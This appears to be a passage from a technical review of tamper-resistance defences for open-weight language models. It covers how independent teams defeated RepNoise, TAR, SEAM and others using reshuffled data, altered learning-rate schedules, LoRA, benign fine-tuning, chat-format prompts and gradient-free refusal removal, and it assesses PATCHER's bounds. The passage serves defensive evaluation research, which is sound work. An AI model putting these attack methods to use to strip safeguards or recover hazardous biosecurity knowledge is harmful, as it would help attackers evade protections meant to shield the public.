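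RepNoise, short for representation noising, does not simulate an attacker. It tries to remove harmful information from the model's activations by minimising

$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \alpha\, L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \beta\, \text{KL}\big(p(z_\theta(x)\mid x)\,\big\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

The first two terms are the ordinary prediction losses on harmless and harmful text, so training keeps the model good at predicting harmless text while making it worse at predicting harmful text. In the third term, $z_\theta(x)$ stands for the activations on a harmful text $x$, $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$ is Gaussian noise, and KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Minimising this term makes the activations on harmful text look like noise, much as random mapping does in TAR. The developers applied RepNoise to Llama-2-7B-Chat and reported that the model still refused more than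 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

### Attacks within the developers' own limits

Both sets of developers assumed an attacker who only fine-tunes. The RepNoise developers tested three learning rates and warned that high rates could break the defence. Tamirisa and colleagues originally claimed that TAR resisted attacks of up to 5,000 steps. Qi and colleagues kept most of their tests within these limits. Their attacks on TAR ran for 1,000 steps, so any that succeeded contradicted the original claim.

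The smallest change Qi and colleagues made was to shuffle the training examples. The code for testing RepNoise had presented them in the same order every time, and the model always gave its most probable answer, so the test had no randomness. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times with shuffled examples, keeping the same model, data, settings and harmfulness classifier. The published results fell within the range of the five runs, but at the two higher learning rates, the most harmful run made the RepNoise model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat after the same attack.

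TAR had the same weakness. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two attacks failed completely and that a third brought accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions back to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each of these attacks five times, the best run of each raised accuracy above 60%, not far below the undefended model's score of about 71%.

An attacker can keep the best run and discard the others. If an attack works in a fraction $p$ of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that it works at least once in $n$ runs is

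$$1-(1-p)^n$$

An attack that works one time in five has a 67% chance of working at least once in five attempts, but a developer who runs it once will usually see it fail.

Qi and colleagues next replaced the developers' training code with a widely used public trainer. The attacks on RepNoise became more reliable and left the defended model as harmful as the undefended one. An error in the original code may explain part of the difference. That code trained the model to predict everything in each example, including the prompt and the padding that makes examples the same length, whereas the public trainer used only the answers. Attacks on TAR also became more stable.

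They also found that 75.3% of the test questions in the RepNoise evaluation appeared in the data used to train the defence and to attack it. This overlap could have helped either side, so they repeated the test with separate data, using up to 4,986 attack examples and 699 test questions. Again they found no significant difference between the defended and undefended models.

TAR's resistance also depended on how the learning rate changed during an attack. One of the original attacks gave erratic results and sometimes failed. When Qi and colleagues changed the attack so that it started with a lower learning rate, it consistently recovered most of the lost accuracy without using more computation.

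Qi and colleagues traced this to the first few steps of fine-tuning. Under the original schedules, the gradients in those steps were extremely large, and they suspect the resulting updates broke the model before it could relearn anything. When the first updates were smaller, the attacker's loss fell smoothly towards zero.

This suggests that TAR may work by making the attacker's fine-tuning unstable, which is less reassuring than the flat, high loss its developers were aiming for. TAR rewards any published weights that leave the attacked model highly uncertain, including weights that have this effect. All the attacks that Tamirisa and colleagues simulated for hazardous knowledge began at their full learning rate, so training didn't penalise a defence that worked only against an abrupt start.

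The LoRA attacks that had worked in the developers' own tests also worked here. Qi and colleagues object to how the original TAR paper averaged such results. Of its 28 biosecurity attacks, 20 used the same fine-tuning approach on the same dataset with different settings, and only two used LoRA. The average therefore gave little weight to the most effective attacks.

### Knowledge that was still there

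Qi and colleagues also tested whether the two defences had removed any knowledge. If a model has really lost some information, fine-tuning on data that does not contain it should not bring it back. Yet fine-tuning the RepNoise model on just 100 harmless examples restored much of its willingness and ability to answer harmful questions. This happened with two sets of examples, one that taught the model a new persona and one made up of ordinary instructions.

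Fine-tuning the TAR-defended model on text from the retain set, which the defence was supposed to leave alone, largely restored its biosecurity accuracy with either trainer. In some runs, its chemical security and cybersecurity scores recovered too.

The RepNoise result is stronger evidence of hidden knowledge than the TAR result, because the TAR retain text came from a collection that Tamirisa and colleagues had filtered for relevance to biology, and some of it may have been related to the test questions. But the RepNoise result less clearly contradicts what the defence's developers had claimed. They had said that RepNoise might work only against data similar to its training data, whereas the TAR developers had included fine-tuning on retain text among their own test attacks.

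Some of the knowledge in the first TAR model was accessible without any change to the weights. The standard WMDP test presents each question as plain text and compares the probabilities the model gives to the four answer letters. On that test, the model scored 24.0%, about what guessing would give. Accuracy rose above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the same questions into Llama 3's usual chat format, let the model answer in its own words, and had GPT-4o or human readers work out which option it had chosen. Even with the standard scoring, adding the usual start-of-text marker raised accuracy to 39.8%.

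TAR's developers had excluded attacks through the prompt, so this result is outside the scope they had stated. It is still a serious problem for their evaluation, because near-random accuracy was their evidence that the safeguard had worked. Qi and colleagues did not run a comparable test on RepNoise.

### The corrections to TAR

Tamirisa and colleagues traced the prompt problem to their retain set, which included a collection of instructions and answers that contained a significant amount of forget-set material. One part of TAR's loss was therefore preserving knowledge that another part was meant to suppress. The contaminated examples were written as instructions and answers, which may be why the knowledge reappeared in the chat format.

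They cleaned the data and retrained the model with the same method and settings. Qi and colleagues tested the corrected model, and it scored between 24% and 28% in all four prompt formats. Apart from the prompt test, the attacks on TAR described above were also run on the corrected model, so cleaning the data had not made it resistant to changes in the fine-tuning.

The other error was in the software that loads training examples. It replaced the researchers' chosen random seeds with a default seed. As a result, the test attacks presented their data only in orders that TAR had already encountered during training. The original tests had therefore measured resistance to familiar sequences of examples, which a real attacker would have no reason to use.

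After fixing this, Tamirisa and colleagues saw the same variation at 1,000 steps that the outside team had found, so they reduced their claim from thousands of steps to hundreds.

The narrower claim changes which failures count against TAR. The 1,000-step attacks with a new data order, trainer or schedule contradicted the original claim but fall outside the revised one. They also don't show whether the gentler schedule would succeed within 500 steps. The LoRA attacks still count against TAR because they succeeded in the revised 500-step tests.

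### What the defence did to the rest of the model

Cleaning the data also made the model worse at ordinary biology. Qi and colleagues wrote 100 basic questions with GPT-4o's help, such as "What is microbiology?" They measured the fluency of the answers by perplexity, which is how unpredictable the text is to another language model. Average perplexity was 3.8 for the undefended model, 5.0 for the first TAR model and 16.4 for the corrected one. Some of the corrected model's answers were strings of unrelated word fragments.

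They then ran a wider set of tests than the TAR paper had used. Because the TAR models were sensitive to small changes in the prompt, they tried two formats and used whichever gave the more favourable result.

| | Undefended | First TAR model | Corrected TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Difficult reasoning (BBH) | 56.1% | 3.4% | 24.9% |
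| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests fulfilled (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |
| Harmful requests fulfilled (HEx-PHI) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

The drop of about 11 points on MMLU was a poor guide to the near-total loss on school mathematics. MMLU only requires the model to give the correct letter a higher probability than the other three. The mathematics, reasoning and programming tests require it to write a coherent answer, and the TAR models often wrote nonsense. A developer relying on MMLU to enforce the capability floor could easily have approved a model that hardly anyone would want to use.

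The last two rows show a different kind of side effect. Before any attack, the corrected model fulfilled more harmful requests than the original. Qi and colleagues suggest that the extra training made the model forget some of its refusal training. They measured these side effects only for TAR, so their results don't show whether RepNoise had similar ones.

### A comparison of eight unlearning methods

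Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) covered more defences in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They compared eight methods for removing hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained eight versions with each method and added the corrected TAR model, for a total of 65 models. They tested each model with five attacks through the prompt and six that changed its weights or activations.

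To rank the methods before any attack, they gave each model an unlearning score. Let $M$ be the original model and $M'$ the model after unlearning. $W$ is accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions, $W_{\text{rand}}$ is the accuracy from guessing, and $U$ is a weighted average of three tests of general ability. The score is

$$S(M') = \frac{[W(M)-W(M')] - [U(M)-U(M')]}{W(M)-W_{\text{rand}}}$$

A model that loses all its hazardous knowledge and none of its general ability scores 1, and the original model scores 0. TAR lowered $W$ by 0.42 but lowered $U$ by 0.38, leaving a net gain of 0.04. Dividing by 0.45, the largest possible fall in $W$, gives a score of 0.09.

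The table shows the highest-scoring version of each method. MT-Bench, which measures the quality of written answers, has half the weight in $U$.

| Method | WMDP before attack | WMDP after the best tampering attack | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 71% | 7.8 | 0.00 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 66% | 7.6 | 0.96 |
| ELM | 24% | 71% | 7.6 | 0.95 |
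| PB&J | 31% | 64% | 7.8 | 0.85 |
| RMU | 26% | 57% | 6.8 | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 65% | 7.1 | 0.78 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 64% | 7.1 | 0.73 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 67% | 1.3 | 0.17 |
| TAR | 28% | 36% | 1.2 | 0.09 |

TAR resisted tampering far better than any other method but came last overall, because its models struggled to write fluently. Only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised TAR's accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Every method that preserved general ability lost more than 30 points of its protection to the best attack. A single training step raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

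Simulating the attacker apparently gave TAR's models some resistance that general damage does not explain. Gradient difference, a simpler method that raises the loss on hazardous text while keeping it steady on other text, damaged fluency almost as much as TAR did, yet attacks brought its accuracy back to 67%. Che and colleagues call TAR's resistance unremarkable given how little general ability its models had left, which is a reasonable view for a developer who needs a model worth publishing.

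The test was also easy for TAR in one respect, because all the fine-tuning attacks ended within 16 steps, while Tamirisa and colleagues had simulated 64. The result is therefore weak evidence about longer attacks. TAR's fluency score is also uncertain, because Qi and colleagues measured 5.3 out of 10 on MT-Bench for the corrected model with one prompt format and 2.3 with another.

Most defences looked much stronger against prompt attacks than against tampering. The best prompt attack raised accuracy only to 28% for representation rerouting and 30% for RepNoise, while the best tampering attack raised it to 66% and 65%. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning attack did at least as well as the best prompt attack. Che and colleagues also tested nine publicly available versions of the same Llama model for resistance to harmful requests, including TAR's refusal model. All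 the models with refusal training were vulnerable to tampering.

### TamperBench: tuning the attack to each model

A real attacker can also adjust an attack to suit a particular model. *TamperBench* ran 40 trials of each attack on each model, with different settings. It kept the most harmful result from the trials in which the model lost no more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. It scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that were specific and convincing as well as compliant.

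They used nine kinds of tampering. Four were fine-tuning on harmless or harmful data, either with LoRA or by updating every weight. Another used harmful data in several languages, and three used training data that included techniques for getting around refusals. The ninth altered the model's internal representations while it was running.

The main test covered 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Five were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had released: TAR, representation rerouting, CRL, LAT and ReFAT. CRL builds on representation rerouting, LAT trains the model against disturbances to its activations, and ReFAT simulates the removal of the model's refusal signal. Every model's harmfulness rose above 0.74 under at least one attack that stayed within the limit on lost ability.

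The defences generally failed to make the attacked models less harmful, and only TAR and CRL showed even partial improvement. The worst-case score was 0.88 for the undefended Llama model, 0.87 for CRL and about 0.76 for TAR. CRL did somewhat better against accidental damage, averaging 0.26 after fine-tuning on harmless data, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model.

TAR's advantage again came with a large loss of capability. Its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Of that gap, 8 percentage points came from not answering in the requested format and the rest from wrong answers. The 10% limit is relative to each model's own starting score, so a successful attack on TAR had to preserve a score of only about 0.16. TAR's lower harmfulness score may also partly reflect worse answers, since a model that complies but writes badly scores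 lower.

The team also applied seven defences themselves to three models: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. This produced a separate group of 21 defended models. They used the settings from each defence's original paper and measured average harmfulness across the malicious attacks:

- TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but had no effect on the other two models.
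- Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD stayed within 0.04 of the undefended score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.
- CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, yet average harmfulness still reached at least 0.70.

Booster and some of the other defences were designed for weaker attackers, so the researchers also ran a test with a LoRA attack limited to 64 steps and 2% harmful data. They tuned the settings of Booster and a version of TAR for this weaker attack. Booster then reduced harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. The version of TAR reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Under the full-strength LoRA attack, all of these models scored at least 0.82 for harmfulness.

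Booster's result on Qwen is encouraging for company-run fine-tuning, which Booster was built for, but not for open-weight models. *TamperBench* did not cover RepNoise or SEAM. Its experiments tested only refusals, so they do not measure how well TAR prevents the recovery of hazardous knowledge.

### Attacks that need no gradient training

All the defences discussed here that simulate an attacker's training assume that the attacker will use gradient-based training. In May 2026, Kuo, Smith and Yadav tested TAR and SEAM against two known methods that involve no gradient training (*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*). Pre-trained models already contain a lot of harmful knowledge, so an attacker who only wants to get past refusals may not need to teach the model anything.

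They report that attack success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the defence, the model and the test. The table shows how the more effective method performed on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, using three sets of harmful requests.

| | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, before attack | 13% | 5% | 7% |
| Undefended, after attack | 85% | 97% | 97% |
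| SEAM, before attack | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| SEAM, after attack | 73% | 96% | 93% |
| TAR, before attack | 5% | 4% | 29% |
| TAR, after attack | 26% | 62% | 33% |

SEAM gave almost no protection on two of the three sets, which agrees with its developers' own test of a direct edit to the weights. TAR held up better, but its starting rate on HarmBench was already 29%, so the summary figure of "below 10%" does not apply there. TAR's HarmBench result after the attack is also uncertain, because Kuo and colleagues give 33% in one place and 77% in another for what they describe as the same search.

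These rates count a request as fulfilled if any of many variants of the attack succeeded. Counting this way raises the rates, but a much smaller search, with the variants chosen in advance, still achieved about 85% of the full rate on average. Kuo and colleagues also trained their own versions of both defences. Their TAR models simulated attacks of only 4 to 16 steps, compared with 64 in the original, so the results may differ from those for TAR's released refusal model.

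Neither method is fine-tuning, so these failures fall outside the scope that Tamirisa and colleagues set for TAR. The failures still matter in practice because the methods are cheap, and an attacker would probably try them before paying for a training run. Both defences in this experiment were meant to protect refusals, so the results do not cover defences that restrict knowledge.

Kuo and colleagues propose a repair called abliteration-resistant tuning, or ART. It adds a simulation of the more effective attack to the training objective, and a developer can combine it with an existing defence. They report that ART reduces the success rates of the two attacks, used separately or together, by 10% to 20%. A reduction of that size would lower the 93% success rate against SEAM on HarmBench to between 73% and 84%, whether the figures are percentage points or proportions of the original rate.

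## What happens when the attacker trains for longer than the defender simulated?

Booster and CTRAP simulate one step of harmful fine-tuning, and TAR simulates 64. Someone who has downloaded a model can run thousands of steps. The protection must therefore last well beyond the final simulated step, although the training objectives reward only what happens up to that step.

### A loss that hardly moves at first

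A harmful task can look almost impossible to learn for the first few dozen steps and then turn out to be easy. The following example is an illustration with made-up numbers. A model has two weights, $u$ and $v$, and outputs their product. The harmful task wants an output of 1, so the attacker's loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(uv-1)^2$$

The attacker starts at $u = v = 0.01$ and takes plain gradient steps of size 0.1. The two weights stay equal, and each step multiplies both by $1 + 0.1(1-uv)$.

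| Step | Output $uv$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.4999 |
| 20 | 0.0045 | 0.4955 |
| 30 | 0.030 | 0.471 |
| 40 | 0.174 | 0.341 |
| 48 | 0.509 | 0.120 |
| 60 | 0.931 | 0.002 |

Both weights grow by almost 10% per step over the first 20 steps, but the loss falls by less than 1%. A defender who ended the simulation there might conclude that the model can't learn the task, even though the output passes 0.5 at step 48 and 0.9 at step 59.

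The start is slow because the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, and both are tiny. The defender could start the weights at 0.001 instead of 0.01, which adds about $\ln 10/\ln 1.1 \approx 24$ steps, so the output passes 0.5 at step 72. Each further tenfold cut adds only about 24 more steps. The attacker can more than offset this delay by taking larger steps. With a step size of 0.5 and weights starting at 0.01, the output passes 0.5 at step 11. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.1, it takes 8 steps from either starting point.

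The example leaves out most of what makes the real problem hard. It has two weights instead of billions, no random variation between batches of data, and no general ability for the attack to damage, so self-destruction is impossible. The defender can only shrink the starting weights, whereas real training can reshape the loss along the whole simulated path and perhaps beyond it. The example shows that a flat loss during a short attack does not guarantee a flat loss later, but not how often real defences fail this way. The defence did not fail this way in the MLAC experiment on BERT-tiny, where the model resisted attacks of up to 1,000 steps after training against only 16.

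### Longer simulations in TAR

Tamirisa and colleagues trained versions of TAR with simulated attacks of $K$ = 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, then ran a 1,000-step biosecurity attack on each. In every version, the attacker's loss stayed on a high plateau before dropping. The plateau was higher and lasted longer with larger $K$.

The researchers conclude that a defender can make a model more robust by using more computing power. This is encouraging because it suggests that TAR's protection depends on something the developer can control, which is how much of the attack to simulate. But the evidence is fairly narrow. The comparison shows the attacker's loss under one type of attack, and does not report how much hazardous knowledge attackers recovered from each version across the 26 attacks in the main test. It also stops at 64 steps, a limit the researchers chose partly to reduce the computing power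 needed for training.

Lengthening the attack takes much more compute for the defender than for the attacker. With one simulated attack in each of 750 outer steps, every step added to the simulation adds 750 steps to the defender's training, while an attacker who extends a real attack by one step runs only that step. Raising $K$ from 8 to 64 therefore raises the number of simulated steps from 6,000 to 48,000.

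TAR's protection lasts longer than its simulation. At $K = 64$, the plateau was consistent for about 500 attack steps, after which the results varied with the order of the data. If that ratio held for longer simulations, resisting a 5,000-step attack would take a $K$ of about 640, or 480,000 simulated steps in total. Nobody has tested whether the ratio holds. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can eventually get around tamper resistance.

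### Six defences under a longer attack

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower and colleagues kept one attack running and measured its effects as it progressed. They tested six defences on four open-weight models: Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β. Four of the defences were Vaccine, Booster, CTRAP and SDD. The fifth, VAA, finds the safety examples that a model forgets most easily during a trial run of harmful fine-tuning and gives them more weight in training. The sixth, SAM-unlearning, looks for weights at which small changes do not bring back what the model has unlearned. Together, the six defences cover three of the four loss templates.

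The attack used LoRA to fine-tune each model on 9,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails, a public dataset of harmful questions and answers, for three passes, or 3,375 steps. The researchers ran it at three learning rates, which gave 72 runs on defended models and 12 on undefended ones. At 21 points in each run, they scored the model's answers to 1,000 new harmful prompts from 0 to 1 for harmfulness and tested its general ability with 600 multiple-choice questions.

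In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The average increase was 0.372, and individual increases ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. The count of 72 includes even the smallest increases, so the comparison with undefended models is more informative. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the choice of defence made almost no difference by the end of the run. The six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528.

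Some attacked models became more useful as well as more harmful. At the highest learning rate, Vaccine on Llama-2 went from a harmfulness of 0.013 to 0.393, while its general ability rose from 0.451 to 0.537. In other runs the attacker paid a price:

- CTRAP on Zephyr went from a harmfulness of 0.028 to 0.521, while its ability fell from 0.574 to 0.501. That drop is far from the collapse CTRAP is meant to cause.
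- VAA on Qwen3 reached a harmfulness of 0.363 partway through and then fell back to 0.241. Its ability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, which is no better than guessing, so the final model would be of little use to anyone.

VAA on Zephyr was the one clear exception, with harmfulness never rising above 0.069 at any learning rate. But the defence had already cut Zephyr's general ability from 0.664 to 0.425 before the attack began, and ability ended at 0.378 after the attack with the highest learning rate. TAR also greatly reduced general ability before any attack.

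Zloczower and colleagues explain the pattern by saying that each defence protects the model only near its published weights or along a short simulated attack, and that further training moves the model out of that region. Their results fit this explanation but do not rule out others. In most of the defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, at around the same point as in the undefended model, so a shorter attack might also have defeated many of the defences. The experiment also did not vary how many steps the defender simulated. Booster and CTRAP simulate one step each, so their failures are weak evidence about a defence that simulates hundreds.

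The experiment has other limits. Each run used a single random seed, and the three learning rates are different attacks, not repeats. All the runs used one dataset and one training objective. The researchers had used the same 600 questions to help choose the settings for four of the defences, so those questions are a less independent test of general ability. They also adapted SAM-unlearning, which was built to restrict hazardous knowledge, to protect refusals instead. They say they cannot tell whether VAA on Zephyr would survive an attack longer than 3,375 steps.

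They did not test TAR. *TamperBench* attacked TAR's released refusal model, but it tuned all the attack settings, including training length, to each model, so the effect of length cannot be separated from that of the other settings.

### PATCHER: hundreds of simulated steps

If defences fail because they simulate too little, a developer could simulate more. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* takes this approach with PATCHER, a method published in June 2026 that protects refusals against full-parameter fine-tuning. PATCHER simulates attacks that run for 300 steps and uses each one many times to save compute.

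Training repeats four operations:

1. Copy the current weights $\theta_{\text{base}}$ and fine-tune the copy on harmful answers for 300 steps, which gives $\theta_{\text{att}}$.
2. Subtract one from the other to find how far the attack moved each weight. The result, $\delta = \theta_{\text{att}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$, is called the attack vector.
3. Hold $\delta$ fixed and train the model for 1,000 steps to give safe answers to harmful prompts, both with the attack vector added and without it.
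4. Discard $\delta$ and start again from the new weights.

In the third operation, the defender minimises

$$\alpha\, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta+\delta) + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)$$

where $L_{\text{safe}}$ is the ordinary prediction loss on safe answers. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.5 in the main experiments. Higher values gave more resistance, but at $\alpha = 1$ training became unstable and the model sometimes wrote incoherent text.

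Over all 15 rounds, the defender makes 15,000 updates but simulates only 4,500 attack steps, compared with 48,000 for TAR's biosecurity version. On the researchers' hardware, PATCHER took 2.25 hours, compared with 1 hour for ordinary safety training. A version that runs the attacker and defender in parallel on separate processors took 1.55 hours but needed about twice as much memory in total.

PATCHER saves this work with two approximations. Like TAR, it uses the first-order approximation. It also keeps using an attack vector $\delta$ after the weights it was computed from have changed. By the end of a round, those weights are 1,000 updates out of date.

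During training, the loss on safe answers rose more slowly under each new simulated attack than under the one before. Because each attack used a new sample of harmful data, resistance to earlier attack vectors seems to have carried over to later ones, at least for data from the same source.

### What the two propositions prove

The paper includes two propositions about these approximations. Let $L_-$ be the attacker's loss, $L_+$ the defender's loss, and $z_T(\theta)$ the weights after $T$ attack steps from $\theta$. The defender simulates $T_{\text{train}}$ steps and the real attacker takes $T_{\text{test}}$. Ideally the defender would follow the true gradient, $\nabla_\theta L_+(z_{T_{\text{test}}}(\theta))$, which accounts for the full attack. It actually follows an estimate $\hat g$, and the relative error is

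$$\sigma = \frac{\lVert \nabla_\theta L_+(z_{T_{\text{test}}}(\theta)) - \hat g\rVert}{\lVert \nabla_\theta L_+(z_{T_{\text{test}}}(\theta))\rVert}$$

Proposition 1 covers the mismatch in length. For a small learning rate $\eta$,

$$\sigma \le \eta\big(M_- T_{\text{test}} + M_+ G\,(T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}})\big) + O(\eta^2)$$

The constants $M_-$ and $M_+$ limit how quickly the gradients of the two losses can change, and $G$ limits the size of the attacker's gradient relative to the defender's. The first term comes from the first-order approximation, and the second from simulating fewer steps than the attacker takes. A longer simulation shrinks the second term, which is the paper's theoretical argument for PATCHER.

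However, the first term depends only on the length of the real attack. Each step the attacker adds raises the bound by $\eta(M_- + M_+G)$, while each step the defender adds to the simulation lowers it by $\eta M_+G$, so the bound keeps growing even if the defender matches the attacker step for step.

Suppose $\eta M_-$ and $\eta M_+G$ are both 0.001 and the attacker takes 2,000 steps. With 300 simulated steps, the two terms add up to 2.0 + 1.7 = 3.7. With 2,000 simulated steps, they add up to 2.0. The exact bound in the proof is larger, about 39.5 for 300 simulated steps and 6.4 for 2,000. Both bounds allow a relative error above 1, so the estimate could point in the opposite direction from the true gradient, and the proposition guarantees nothing in either case for these values. The actual error could still be much smaller than the bound.

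Proposition 2 covers the reuse of attack vectors. After $k$ updates with the same $\delta$, taken from an attack of $T$ steps,

$$\sigma \le B_\eta + \eta^2 M_- M_+ T k + O(\eta^3), \qquad B_\eta = (1-\eta M_-)^{-T} - 1$$

$B_\eta$ is the error from the first-order approximation and does not depend on $k$. Reuse adds a term in $\eta^2$, which is small when the learning rate is small and $k$ is not too large. If $\eta M_-$ and $\eta M_+$ are both 0.001 and $T$ is 300, the exact bound is 0.46 after 200 updates, 0.75 after 500 and 2.4 after 1,000.

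In the experiments, the model similarly fulfilled more harmful requests after an attack when the researchers had reused each vector for more updates. It fulfilled 8.8% of the harmful requests on AdvBench with 200 updates, 11.0% with 500, and 18.2% with 1,000, the setting in their main results.

Neither proposition covers both approximations at once. The first assumes a fresh simulated attack at every update, and the second assumes the real attack is exactly as long as the simulated one. Both describe plain gradient descent, but the experiments use AdamW for both the attacker and the defender.

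More importantly, both propositions bound the error in a gradient, not the harm an attacked model can do. Even with the exact gradient, a defender would know only which small change to the weights helps most against a given attack, not whether any useful set of weights can survive the attack or whether training would find such weights.

### How well PATCHER held up

The main tests used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model that the researchers first trained to follow instructions. The standard attack updated all the weights for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 school mathematics problems. The table shows attack success rates after this training, averaged over five runs, for harmful examples from two sources.

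| Harmful data in the attack | Test set | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | AdvBench | 56.0% | 18.2% |
| BeaverTails | BeaverTails | 38.8% | 18.1% |
| BeaverTails | HEx-PHI | 58.6% | 26.5% |
| Toxic-DPO | AdvBench | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Toxic-DPO | BeaverTails | 25.2% | 15.7% |
| Toxic-DPO | HEx-PHI | 71.1% | 57.3% |

PATCHER cut the success rate of attacks using BeaverTails data by more than half on every test set, but the simulated attacker had trained on a separate part of the same dataset. Protection was much weaker against Toxic-DPO, which comes from a different source. In that case, the difference on AdvBench was under five points, less than the standard deviation of 6.2 points for ordinary safety training. Results for a third source, PKU-SafeRLHF, were in between, with an average cut of 36.9% compared with the next best method. PKU-SafeRLHF may be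 a less independent test than Toxic-DPO because it has the same lead author as BeaverTails.

The 2,000-step attack also uses only about a third more harmful examples than the simulation, although it has 6.7 times as many steps. Only a fifth of its examples are harmful, so at four examples per step the model trains on about 1,600 harmful examples, counting repeats, compared with 1,200 in the simulation. Zloczower and colleagues trained their models on 27,000, counted the same way, with no harmless examples mixed in.

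PATCHER's advantage over ordinary training stayed roughly constant when its developers ran the attack for more steps on the same data, but shrank when they gave the attacker more data. They suggest that a larger dataset pushes the weights in more varied directions, some of which the simulated attacks never covered.

PATCHER gave little protection with 50 simulated steps. Protection improved quickly as the simulation was lengthened to 300 steps, and more slowly after that. Its developers attribute the slowdown to differences between the simulated and real data, which simulating the same data for longer would not fix.

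The size of the benefit depends heavily on which model judges the answers. The main results use Qwen3-Max, but the developers also scored the BeaverTails attack with four other judges. The table gives the average success rate over the three test sets.

| Judge | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 51.1% | 20.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.6% | 16.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 21.4% | 15.7% |
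| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 13.5% | 10.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 15.5% | 11.5% |

PATCHER did better than ordinary training with every judge, but the reduction in harmful answers was 59% with Qwen3-Max as the judge and between 22% and 27% with the others. A student who labelled 650 answers by hand marked 137 as harmful and Qwen3-Max marked 139, though both marked only 108 of the same answers. The similar totals support Qwen3-Max's overall rate. The published counts don't separate PATCHER from ordinary training, so they don't show how large the difference between the two is.

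On Llama-3-8B, the largest model tested, PATCHER substantially reduced the AdvBench success rate, from 90.7% to 56.4%, but the attacked model still fulfilled more than half of the requests.

The comparison with TAR is weak evidence that PATCHER is the better method. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model trained with the PATCHER team's version of TAR fulfilled 91.2% of AdvBench requests after the attack, compared with 56.0% for a model with ordinary safety training. An earlier version of *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* left TAR out of the comparison because the team could not get it to produce stable text. In the revised version, the team set TAR's tamper-resistance weight to 4.0, whereas Tamirisa and colleagues used 0.1 for refusals. For Llama-3-8B, the team used the released TAR model, which did better than ordinary safety training on two of the three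 test sets and worse on the third.

PATCHER's developers also varied the attack and found several weaknesses. Raising the attacker's learning rate fivefold brought the average success rate to 64.4%, compared with 79.9% for ordinary training. LoRA attacks at the same higher learning rate reached 61.0% or more. When the attacker trained on preferences between harmful answers and refusals before ordinary fine-tuning, PATCHER did about as badly as ordinary training, with 44.6% against 46.8% in one version and 42.1% against 40.7% in another. All of these attacks ran for the standard 2,000 steps or used the standard data, so none needed a larger budget. The developers suggest adding other learning rates, optimisers and losses to the simulated attacks.

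No outside team appears to have published an attack on PATCHER as of early December 2026, so it has not yet had the independent testing that TAR and RepNoise went through.

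## What do these failures show about committing to a defence first?

In Heinrich von Stackelberg's original model of 1934, moving first is an advantage. Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. If both firms choose their output at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If one firm can commit to its output first, it makes 6 units, and the other firm's best reply is to make 3. The leader then earns 18 and the follower 9. The leader gains because the follower does better by cutting its own output than by raising it.

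A developer who publishes a defended model also commits first, but an attacker has no similar reason to give way.

### What a leader needs to know

*Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) gives a more general guarantee. It shows that a player's equilibrium payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high when that player leads as when both sides choose at once. The result assumes that the follower always chooses a best reply and, in games with a finite list of options, that the leader can commit to a random mixture of them. To use this result, the leader has to know the follower's options and payoffs.

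The leader must then work out what to commit to. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 that a computer can do this efficiently for two players, given a table of both players' payoffs for every pair of choices. If the leader is unsure which of several kinds of follower it faces, the problem is NP-hard, meaning no efficient general method is known.

A weight release meets these conditions poorly:

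- **Options.** The second firm chooses one number. An attacker chooses every detail of the training, or skips fine-tuning altogether, and may use a method that nobody had thought of when the developer published the weights.
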